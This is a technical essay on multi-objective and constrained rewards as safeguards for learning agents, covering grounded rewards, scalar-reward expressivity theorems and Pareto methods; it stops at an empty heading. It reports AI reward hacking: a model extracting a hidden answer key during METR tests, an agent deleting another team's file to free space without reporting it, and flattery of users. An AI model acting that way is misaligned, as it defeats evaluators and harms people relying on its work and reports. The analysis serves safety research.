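# Multi-objective and constrained rewards as safeguards for agents that learn from real-world signals

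## Grounded rewards and what a safeguard has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. For decades that number mostly came from games and simulators, where winning is easy to define. Some researchers now want to take it from real-world measurements, such as a person's resting heart rate, a building's energy use, a shop's sales or a pupil's test results. These measurements are plentiful and often conflict. If a designer adds them into one number, the program may push up whichever is easiest to raise, and people may lose the means to steer it. The main alternatives are to keep the measurements separate, to set limits on some of them, and to leave the trade-offs to people.

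### Agents, rewards and proxies

The program that acts is the agent: a Go player, a robot arm, a language model that operates a computer. At each step the agent observes something of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which in the standard set-up is a single number. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy, and training consists of changing the policy until the rewards add up to more. David Silver, the researcher behind the Go program AlphaGo, wrote of strategies that lead to the greatest long-term rewards when Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explained the method to a general audience. "Long-term" matters here. The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all its future rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

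G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 39 per cent as much as the first. An agent with γ close to 1 will accept low rewards for a week if that leads to higher rewards over the year. This is desirable in a fitness coach, but it also makes the agent's individual actions hard to judge as they happen.

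The formula does not include the designer's purpose. A reward that measures something else in place of that purpose is a proxy, such as a step count for fitness or an exam mark for command of Spanish. Most proxies work well enough across the behaviour their designers had in mind. People who walk more, for example, are generally fitter. But training searches for the policy with the highest return, and some policies raise the step count without improving fitness. A better search is more likely to find one of them.

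### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton make a prominent argument for taking rewards from the world. They object that language models have typically learned from what they call human prejudgement, in which people judge one or more answers before anyone has acted on them. A grounded reward comes from the consequences of the agent's actions, as instruments or people in its environment register them.

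In their most everyday example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and scores it is prejudging the cake, while a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. People can therefore still provide such rewards, provided they report on what happened to them.

The argument for grounded rewards is that an agent that learns from raters cannot discover a strategy the raters undervalue, because they will mark it down. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Mathematics is an unusually easy case, because any proof the system accepts is valid, so the proxy hardly differs from the purpose. Resting heart rate is a much looser proxy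 for health. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this gap in their chapter, where they say that earlier reinforcement learning in games and simulators never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to have many signals to learn from, where a signal is any measured quantity that may enter the reward. Their examples include cost, error rates, profit, exam results, likes, income, pleasure, pain, speed and energy consumption. One could build a separate agent for each. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) had already hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, and Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that scalar (single-number) reward is not enough. Even if the hypothesis is right, an agent rewarded only for likes would use those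 abilities to get likes. Silver and Sutton concede that an agent pursuing one signal does not, on the surface, give users a general-purpose system that they can steer.

They propose a reward that changes with the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment, and outputs one scalar. If a user asks for help with her fitness, the network might select heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken from everything her devices record, and combine them into a number that the agent learns to raise. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the same network could return exam results.

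The user also reports from time to time how satisfied she is, and fine-tuning the network on these reports may change which signals it selects or how it combines them. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent optimises grounded signals and does most of its learning. The upper level optimises for the user's feedback, in the hope that a little human data can direct a great deal of autonomous learning.

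This approach is attractive because nobody has to get the reward right the first time. Silver and Sutton compare it to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they find that someone has gamed the system. They apply this to the old thought experiment in which a machine turns the whole Earth into paperclips, arguing that signs of human concern would change the reward well before that happened.

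Yet all of the steering depends on one number. The chapter leaves open what the network should do when more steps mean less sleep. A user's report that she is unhappy doesn't identify which signal got too much weight, and she has to notice the harm before she can report it. Her satisfaction is also a signal, which an agent could learn to raise by flattery as well as by good advice. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that such feedback may be viewed as the agent's single overall objective, but it would still be a proxy, only at a higher level. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, has objected that the proposal leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved.

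The two of them offer the scheme as a sketch and expect that other approaches may work. They accept that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents that leave human ways of thinking behind may be harder to interpret. They write that a reward function that corrects itself over time comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They take some comfort in the pace of the physical world, since a drug trial cannot finish overnight, however capable the agent that designed the drug. That pace does much less to slow an agent whose actions have consequences within seconds, such as one that trades, sells or writes code.

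Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an essay on his plans. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton as a cofounder of Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

### Exploitation in current systems

Single-metric exploitation means raising one measured signal in a way that doesn't serve the signal's purpose. It is a form of reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the designer wanted, and in 2026 it is common enough to make measurements of AI capabilities unreliable.

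In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

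The signal there was a test score, and the model was being tested, not trained, but training offers the same opportunity to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* attributes many recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for furthering a quantifiable outcome, and notes that the method can also lead to tactics such as finding a hidden answer key.

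A case from the security company Gray Swan is closer to the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was told to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion increased free space, which is a clear example of a grounded signal. Cheating rates on the test ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the behaviour is not a fixed property of capable models. However, a low rate over 25 set scenarios is weak evidence about an agent that spends months learning to raise one user's numbers.

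### Three alternatives and two tests

The usual way to combine signals is a weighted sum: the designer multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results. With two signals, activity and recovery, the reward is

r = w₁ × activity + w₂ × recovery

and the weights w₁ and w₂ settle in advance how much recovery the agent should give up for a unit of activity. Silver and Sutton's network is more flexible, since it can change the combination over time and need not simply add, but it too ends in one number.

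Designers have three other options. They can keep the signals separate in a reward vector, a list with one entry per signal, so that a gain on one entry cannot hide a loss on another. They can turn some signals into limits, so that the agent maximises activity, for example, only among policies that keep recovery above a set minimum. Or they can leave the trade-off to people, who compare what several policies achieve, choose one, and may later change their choice. The three options combine easily, and people choosing among policies will usually need to see the separate entries of the vector.

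A fictional fitness agent illustrates the differences. It can recommend one of three weekly plans, each scored separately for activity and recovery, where higher is better. The scores are made up.

| Weekly plan | Activity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 1 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 |
| Rest | 1 | 10 |

The Push plan is hard training every day on little sleep. The Rest plan is mostly sleep and a gentle walk. No plan is better than another on both scores, so the measurements alone don't determine which is best, and a keen amateur before a race and a patient after an operation would reasonably disagree about it. Whatever the design, the agent's behaviour reflects somebody's view of the trade-off, perhaps the user's, or perhaps that of a designer who chose the two weights without ever meeting the user.

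A first test for any safeguard is therefore controllability, which is how predictably a person can change the agent's behaviour by changing its weights, its limits or the chosen policy. Suppose a user on Push wants somewhat more recovery and adjusts the control she has been given. If the agent moves her to Balance, the control works as she would expect. If it keeps her on Push through several adjustments and then jumps to Rest, she cannot predict what the control will do. A design can fail this test even if it guarantees that enough adjustment will eventually change something.

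The other test is resistance to single-metric exploitation, which an agent can fail in two ways. It may raise a user's activity by sacrificing her recovery, as Push does, even though she wanted to be healthy. Or it may raise her activity score without any more exercise, for example by suggesting that she wear her step counter on a bumpy bus ride. Her recovery score need not fall on the bus, so a design that catches the first failure can easily miss the second.

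A design can pass one test and fail the other. An agent may respond smoothly to every change its user makes and still inflate the step count, while an agent with tamper-proof sensors may have a trade-off that nobody can alter. The weighted sum is the baseline for both tests because it is simple and works with ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward vector, a limit or a human choice adds machinery and work for people, so it is justified only if it does better than the sum on at least one test.

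## What one weighted sum can and cannot express

A designer with several signals has to decide, before anything else, whether one number will do. The obvious candidate is the weighted sum, which extends from two signals to any number of them:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the signals at one step. Doubling all the weights doubles every policy's return without changing how the policies rank, so only the ratios between weights matter. With two signals, the designer therefore chooses only one number, the weight w on activity, and recovery can have weight 1 − w.

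### The case for one number

If all the signals share one discount factor, the return from the weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of their separate returns. An agent that maximises r therefore trades long-run activity against long-run recovery at a known rate.

Standard algorithms can do this without modification. They assume a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the environment and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Every such process has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which criticises several of the field's habits, grants that this model provides efficient and well-understood algorithms.

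In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse attitudes. Their best example is the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose reward in Go was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence. Its designers didn't have to choose a weight for influence, because influence matters only as much as it contributes to winning. When conflicting quantities all serve one measurable end, a scalar reward for that end is probably the best choice, since training will find better trade-offs than a designer would. It's less clear what the end would be for a fitness user, who may want recovery for its own sake.

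After a 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an essay by the speakers. The remark fits his reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which is about abilities. The reward hypothesis matters more for safeguards because it concerns whether one number can express what a user wants.

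### A plan that no weight selects

The three fitness plans are enough to cause trouble. With weight w on activity and 1 − w on recovery, their rewards are

Push: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w

Balance: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

Rest: 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

| w | Push | Balance | Rest | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 8.2 | Rest |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5 | 6.4 | Rest |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Push or Rest |
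| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5 | 4.6 | Push |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 5 | 2.8 | Push |

Balance beats Push only if w is below 4/9, and it beats Rest only if w is above 5/9, so no weight selects it. A user who starts at 0.8 and keeps lowering the weight sees no change until it passes 0.5, when the agent switches from Push to Rest. This is a failure of controllability, even though all three plans are on the Pareto front, the set of policies where improving on one signal means doing worse on another.

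A graph shows why. Each plan is a point, with activity on the horizontal axis and recovery on the vertical one. All the points that earn the same weighted reward lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the reward means sliding this line away from the origin until it reaches the last plan. Balance lies slightly inside the straight line that joins Push to Rest, in a concave region of the front, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes Balance before it reaches the last plan. If Balance scored 6 on both axes, it would lie outside the line from Push to Rest, and any weight between 4/9 and 5/9 would select it. How well the sum works as a control therefore depends on the shape of the front, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

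*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this the first of its technical objections to Silver's group, in a footnote that cites earlier work. The objection doesn't hold if randomised policies are allowed and only averages matter, because the front then has no dents and the sum loses nothing by passing over Balance. For example, a user who tosses a coin each week between Push and Rest averages 5.5 on both scores, which is better than Balance on both. But she never has a balanced week, and the average won't protect her if one Push week is enough to injure her. The sum doesn't reliably produce the coin toss either. At w = 0.5, Push, Rest and every mixture of the two tie at 5.5, and at any other weight one of the pure plans wins, so the control still jumps from one extreme to the other.

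Their next objection is that a weighted sum can't always express strict priorities. A surgeon might want a patient's recovery to come first, with activity deciding only between plans that are equally good for recovery. This preference is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. If there are only a handful of plans, a small enough weight on activity gives the same choice. But no weight works for ranking every possible policy. With any positive weight, there will be some pair of policies where a gain in activity outweighs a very small loss of recovery, and with zero weight, activity can't break ties.

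Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a vector reward can adapt faster when its goals change. At w = 0.5, the fitness agent receives 5.5 from Push and 5.5 from Rest. If it has observed only these totals, it can't predict which plan will do better when the user changes the weight to 0.6, so it has to try both again. An agent that had recorded the separate rewards, such as 10 and 1 for Push, could calculate the answer immediately. A designer can get much of this benefit with a scalar agent by logging the signals and recomputing old rewards under the new weights, though that amounts to keeping the vector.

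The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat scalar reward as the general problem and multi-objective learning as a specialised one. The other group replies that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also handle scalars, but not the other way round. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle which methods work better in practice.

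Vamplew and colleagues base part of their argument on animals. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days, and they doubt that one reward signal could combine the two. They accept that part of the prefrontal cortex may represent something like a common currency of value, but point out that its exchange rates change with circumstances, as food becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a scalar reward, because a reward could depend on how hungry the animal is and still be one number.

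### What the theorems prove

Whether a scalar reward can express a goal depends on what counts as expressing it. If the goal is for the agent to follow one known policy, a scalar reward can always express it, provided the policy is deterministic and needs no memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) constructs such a reward by giving the agent +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A designer could get Balance this way by rewarding the agent for recommending it. But she would have to know beforehand that Balance was right, whereas the appeal of grounded rewards was that the agent might find something its designers had not thought of.

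Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore use a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the poor ones. They do so because training rarely finds the best policy on hard problems, so the reward has to favour the better of two imperfect ones. They consider goals that rank policies by their expected returns on each of several signals. They proved that if any Markov reward, one that depends only on the present state and action, gives the same ranking as such a goal, then a weighted sum of the signals does too.

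A designer who knows that no weights will reproduce her ranking can stop looking for a cleverer formula over the same states and actions. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can express four ordinary goals: making the worst signal as good as possible, ranking signals by priority, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one signal once another has reached a minimum. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy already meets.

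The theorem applies only when the scalar problem must have the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor as the original and must rank all policies in the same order. A weighted sum that ranks some pairs of policies wrongly may still lead training to a good policy. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by approximating such a goal with a scalar reward, and in practice that may be the more important question.

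An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), shows that some tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward, even when there are no separate signals to combine. Such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent might take. In one, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Suppose a reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal. Then left and up are both optimal moves in any square the two policies share, so a policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is also optimal. The reward can't exclude this mixed policy, because the value of a move doesn't depend on what the agent would do elsewhere.

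These failures also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested whether some reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and the share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, though it needs a full model of the environment. Their proofs assume a finite environment and deterministic policies, and they do not consider how a reward affects learning speed.

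They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a warning for agents that learn in the real world. Skalse and Abate found something similar for instructions about what an agent should remain able to do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In any one known environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this by listing the states from which return is possible, but apart from trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment.

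*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. It proves that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of the preferences |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or the two are equally good |
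| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C never changes which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount that depends only on that experience |

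The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is new. Each can conflict with something people reasonably want. Completeness rules out incomparable values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. Similarly, a user may have no exchange rate between sleep and race times, in which case the one in the weighted sum comes from the designer's choice of weights.

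A limit can make preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small abstract environment, and the fitness plans give the same result. Suppose a user wants as much activity as possible, provided her average recovery is at least 4. She prefers Balance to Push, because Push breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with Rest, Push and Rest average 5.5 for both activity and recovery, while Balance and Rest average 3 for activity and 7.5 for recovery. Both mixtures keep to the limit, so she now prefers the one with Push, which has more activity. No scalar reward that the agent maximises in expectation can reproduce this reversal.

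A defender of the hypothesis can answer that such preferences are irrational, since decision theory treats the axioms as requirements of rationality. That answer is fair if the limit is a rough way of expressing that poor recovery is very bad, because a steep enough penalty might express that better. It is less convincing when the limit is imposed from outside, as with a monthly energy budget or a legal ceiling on average emissions, because a firm that has to respect such a ceiling isn't confused about what it values.

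### Richer states and non-linear rewards

Most of these results concern Markov rewards. A scalar reward can get around them because it need not be a weighted sum and can depend on more than the present moment. Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar observation from the environment and let the environment depend on the entire history. Their claim is therefore broader than the one that Abel's group and Skalse and Abate refute.

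For a single decision, one reward number can solve the fitness problem if the designer combines the two scores non-linearly instead of adding them. If the agent's reward is the lower of the two scores, Push earns 1, Rest earns 1 and Balance earns 5. Multiplying the scores also works, since Push and Rest then earn 10 each and Balance earns 25.

Rewarding balance between signals is harder over several steps. Suppose a two-day schedule of a hard session and then complete rest scores 10 for activity and 0 for recovery on the first day, and 0 and 10 on the second. A steady schedule scores 3 for each on both days. The alternating schedule totals 10 for each signal and the steady one only 6. But if the reward is the lower of the two scores each day, the alternating schedule earns 0 in total and the steady one earns 6. The designer wanted balance over the whole period, but this reward favors balance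 within each day, even when that makes both totals considerably lower.

Memory repairs this. Let the state include running totals of activity and recovery, and pay the agent each day for any rise in the lower total. The alternating schedule now earns 0 and then 10, and the steady one earns 3 and then 3, which is the ranking the designer wanted. The trick is general. Bowling and colleagues point out that any preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms give every history a utility, and that the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility it brings:

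reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Enlarging the state also deals with attitudes to risk. A cautious user might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply the usual risk-averse utility functions to the return across all possible paths. But an agent that remembers what it has collected so far can judge whether it has enough to risk the gamble. Later work that Bowling's group cite, some of it by the same people, resolves one of Abel's counterexamples in the same way.

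So the defence works for any goal that amounts to an expected utility over complete histories, and many goals do. In general, though, computing the reward requires remembering the complete history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. Abel and colleagues add that learning from such rewards gets harder as histories get longer, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly. In the fitness case two running totals are enough, but those totals are the separate signals, stored in the state instead of the reward, so the designer has still kept the vector and merged it later.

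A reward with memory also can't express every goal. The limit on average recovery violates independence, one of the four axioms the trick relies on. However much of the past a reward takes into account, its expected value for a half-and-half mixture is the average of its expected values for the two halves, so the reversal can't occur. Such a reward can't express incomparable values either, because an agent that can't rank two histories has no utility function whose differences could serve as rewards.

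### Setting the weights

Even if the goal really is linear, the designer still has to find the weights, which are harder to interpret than they look because they depend on units. If the designer measures recovery from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the plans become 10 and 10 for Push, 5 and 50 for Balance, and 1 and 100 for Rest. The plans themselves are the same, but the switch from Rest to Push moves from w = 0.5 to about 0.91, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the designer fixes the scales.

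Dividing each signal by its range removes the units, but the range depends on which policies the designer has seen. If a better-trained agent reaches activity levels that no earlier policy could, the old range no longer fits. A weight also doesn't measure importance in the everyday sense. A user who chooses 0.6 because activity matters slightly more to her gets Push, just as she would at 0.99. How often a signal arrives matters too, because one that arrives every minute adds up far faster than one that arrives once a month.

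Designers therefore tend to set weights by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the weights. Each round can require a full training run. Four signals have three independent weight ratios, so trying ten values of each would take a thousand runs. If one signal is much easier to raise than the others, it can dominate the agent's behaviour even under weights that seemed sensible before training.

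*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the reward weights for OpenAI's agents that played Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five heroes fight each other. The weights include 5 for winning, −1 for a hero's own death and −2 for losing the courier that carries the team's items. Winning, the agents' main purpose, was the primary signal. Most of the others were auxiliary signals, meant to make learning easier by rewarding progress along the way.

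Some events had negative weights even though the designers weren't trying to discourage them. A last hit, which is the final blow that kills a unit and earns gold for it, had a weight of −0.16. It also brings gold and experience, which had positive weights of their own, so the −0.16 reduced the total to about 0.4. Killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6, probably for a similar reason. When signals overlap like this, an outsider can't tell from the sign of a weight what the designers wanted, and anyone who changes the weight on gold also changes what a last hit is worth.

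Other parts of the formula also changed the weights' effect. A parameter called team spirit set how far heroes shared their rewards, from 0, where each kept its own, to 1, where all five split everything equally. At full team spirit, a reward listed for the team totaled five times as much as a reward of the same size listed for a single hero. The formula also adjusted rewards for game time, because players become much more powerful as a match goes on. The reward design loosely followed a known method for adding auxiliary rewards without changing which policy is best, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the method's guarantees do not apply to this design.

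Each Dota 2 match ends in a win or a loss, so anyone adjusting those weights could check them against games won. The designer of a fitness agent has no equivalent score. If a trial set of weights produces Push, she needs somebody's opinion of Push before she knows whether to try another set.

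## Choosing the signals and learning from a reward vector

With a reward vector, the designer can put off that judgement until she has seen what several policies achieve, but she must decide before training which measurements get their own entries. Merging too many gives each entry the faults of a weighted sum, while merging too few makes the agent slow to train and its policies hard to compare.

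### Which signals to keep apart

Signals that matter to different people usually belong in separate entries of the reward vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes a dam at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream need water stored through winter and spring for the irrigation season, but a fuller lake raises the flood risk for people on its shores. An engineer who combines irrigation and flooding into one reward decides how much flood risk people on the shore should bear for the sake of the crops. Hayes and colleagues argue that a council or government, rather than AI engineers, should make that decision once it can see the options.

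A single quantity can also affect people unequally. In another of their examples, an agent that controls city traffic treats pollution as one signal, and a map of the results then shows high levels around a school. The remedy is to split the signal into one entry for the whole city and one for places such as schools and hospitals. Designers would never have seen the problem in the citywide figure, so they should expect to revise their list of signals after seeing what the first policies do.

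Time scale also matters, as in Vamplew and colleagues' contrast between pain and hunger. For the fitness user, a strained tendon matters today, while aerobic fitness builds over months. With a discount of 0.9 per day, a gain 30 days away counts for about 4 per cent of the same gain now, so a discount suited to tendon strain makes the agent nearly indifferent to fitness. Separate entries in the reward vector allow separate discounts, although the standard model of multi-objective learning has only one. With two discounts, maximising a weighted sum of the returns is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

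Irreversible harm should also have its own entry. The user can make up a missed training session next week but can't undo a torn ligament, yet in a weighted sum enough extra sessions will eventually outweigh the injury. A separate entry makes that trade visible, though it doesn't forbid it. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If it has learned a single value, it can only report that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 units lower. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the trade-off.

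Signals from sensors that measure the same thing by different means are also worth keeping separate. On the bumpy bus, the user's step count rises but her heart rate doesn't. Averaging the two into one activity score hides this discrepancy, which is the best evidence that something is wrong. Vamplew and colleagues note that the body similarly tracks salt through taste, signals related to ingestion and detectors in the blood. Two sensors of the same type would add much less, since the bus would probably cause the same error in both. Adding more sensors also doesn't help detect a harm that none of them measures.

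Designers can safely merge some signals. If a building's agent buys electricity and gas at market prices, those prices already give the exchange rate, so one entry for cost is enough. It is reasonable to keep two signals separate only if someone with a say might want to trade them at a different rate. Without such a test, the list of signals gets long. Hayes and colleagues cite work that considers seventeen objectives for buying a tank.

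### Scales, gaps and overlaps

The entries still need comparable scales, because most training methods combine them at some stage. *MOON-RL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to multi-objective design problems, multiplies each objective by a fixed factor chosen from the ranges in a small set of feasible designs. For one problem the factors are 0.1 and 20, which implies that one objective's raw values were around 200 times the other's. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each signal by the largest return seen so far in training. This scaling adapts as the agent improves, but it also changes what a given weight means. Fixed factors are probably better for a control that someone will use for years, even if they fit the later policies less well.

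Sensors also fail. Suppose the user's watch runs out of battery and records no sleep. If the software stores a zero, the agent learns that its advice that day caused a sleepless night. If the software fills in her usual seven hours, a policy can earn more reward by making missing readings more likely on bad nights. With a vector, the agent can skip the update for sleep and still learn from activity, whereas a summed reward can't be computed when a term is missing. Skipping also introduces bias if most missing readings fall on bad nights, so the designer should record how often each reading goes missing.

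When signals overlap, whatever they share counts more than once. If a vector contains steps, distance, active minutes and recovery, equal weights give movement three-quarters of the total. But dropping the duplicates isn't always right. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate models to score a chatbot's answers on about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. Some scores correlated fairly strongly, yet the combined score predicted human preferences less accurately when Williams used fewer principles. These scores came from another language model's judgements, so they aren't grounded rewards, but the finding about overlap probably applies to grounded rewards too. Signals that agree in past data may also diverge once an agent starts to exploit one of them, as steps and heart rate do on the bus.

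Separate scores can also reveal a preference that a designer might never notice in a single learned score. When Williams fitted weights to human preference data, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which suggested that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A designer who dislikes this can set the weight to zero without collecting the feedback again.

### Values, dominance and the Pareto front

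The formal model for learning from a vector is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It is the ordinary model with one change: the reward **r** at each step is a list of two or more numbers. The value of a policy π is therefore also a list, with the expected return on each signal:

**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

E denotes the average over all possible random outcomes. If we treat the fitness plans' weekly scores as returns, Push has the value (10, 1) and Rest has the value (1, 10).

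One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. Suppose the agent also finds a policy, Drift, that scores 4 on both signals. Balance dominates Drift. Push doesn't dominate it, despite much higher activity, because Push scores lower than Drift on recovery. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Dominance compares each signal only with itself, so changing a signal's units doesn't change the front, though it does change what a weight on that signal means.

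A smaller set, called a convex coverage set, is enough if the user's preferences are linear. For every choice of weights, it contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum.

| Plan | Activity, recovery | On the Pareto front | Needed for linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 10, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Balance | 5, 5 | Yes | No |
| Rest | 1, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | 4, 4 | No: Balance dominates it | No |

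The smaller set is often far easier to compute. With finitely many states and actions it can always be finite, while the full front often contains infinitely many policies. The smaller set also suffices for non-linear preferences if the agent may randomise and only averages matter, because mixtures of its policies can match or beat any other policy. For example, a coin toss between Push and Rest beats Balance. Hayes and colleagues warn against randomising in some settings. Nobody should consider a dam policy that might drain the whole reservoir onto a town, and patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random. A designer who rules out randomising needs the full front if preferences may be non-linear.

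Neither set determines which policy to choose. Dominance eliminates only Drift, so an agent that has just the vector has no basis for recommending Push over Rest. It needs weights, some other utility function (a rule that turns the vector into one number), a limit, or a person who picks a policy. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by treating each signal as a player and letting the players vote or bargain. Hayes and colleagues object that the resulting compromise comes with no guarantee for the user. Voting rules are meant to balance the interests of several parties, but activity and recovery are signals about one person, and only her interests are at stake.

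### Training one policy per weight

The simplest way to get many policies is to choose a grid of weights and train a separate agent for each set of weights. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard small problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). A submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every move, and more distant treasures are worth more. Their version has ten optimal policies on a concave front. They trained agents with 11 sets of weights, in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials.

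The weighted sum found two of the ten policies, the nearest treasure and the farthest. A non-linear rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall on any signal from the best value seen for that signal, found three. Pareto Q-learning found nine. It stores every undominated value vector for each state and action instead of using weights, and discards a vector when a better one appears. It settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two methods took about 150,000.

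Hypervolume, the common measure of success in this field, would have hidden much of the difference. It is the area, or volume with more than two signals, that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. The two policies from the weighted sum covered 97 per cent of the best possible hypervolume because they lay at the extremes. A user looking for a moderate policy would have found none, so a high hypervolume is weak evidence of controllability.

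Pareto Q-learning didn't scale to Shah and Jeewa's other test, a larger grid world with three signals, because it stores its value sets in a lookup table. The weighted sum did better there than the non-linear rule. But training the weighted sum with 64 sets of weights, for 800,000 steps each, produced only 14 distinct policies according to the paper's text and 12 according to its table. Most of the computation went to runs that repeated other runs' policies or found nothing useful.

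### One network for all weights

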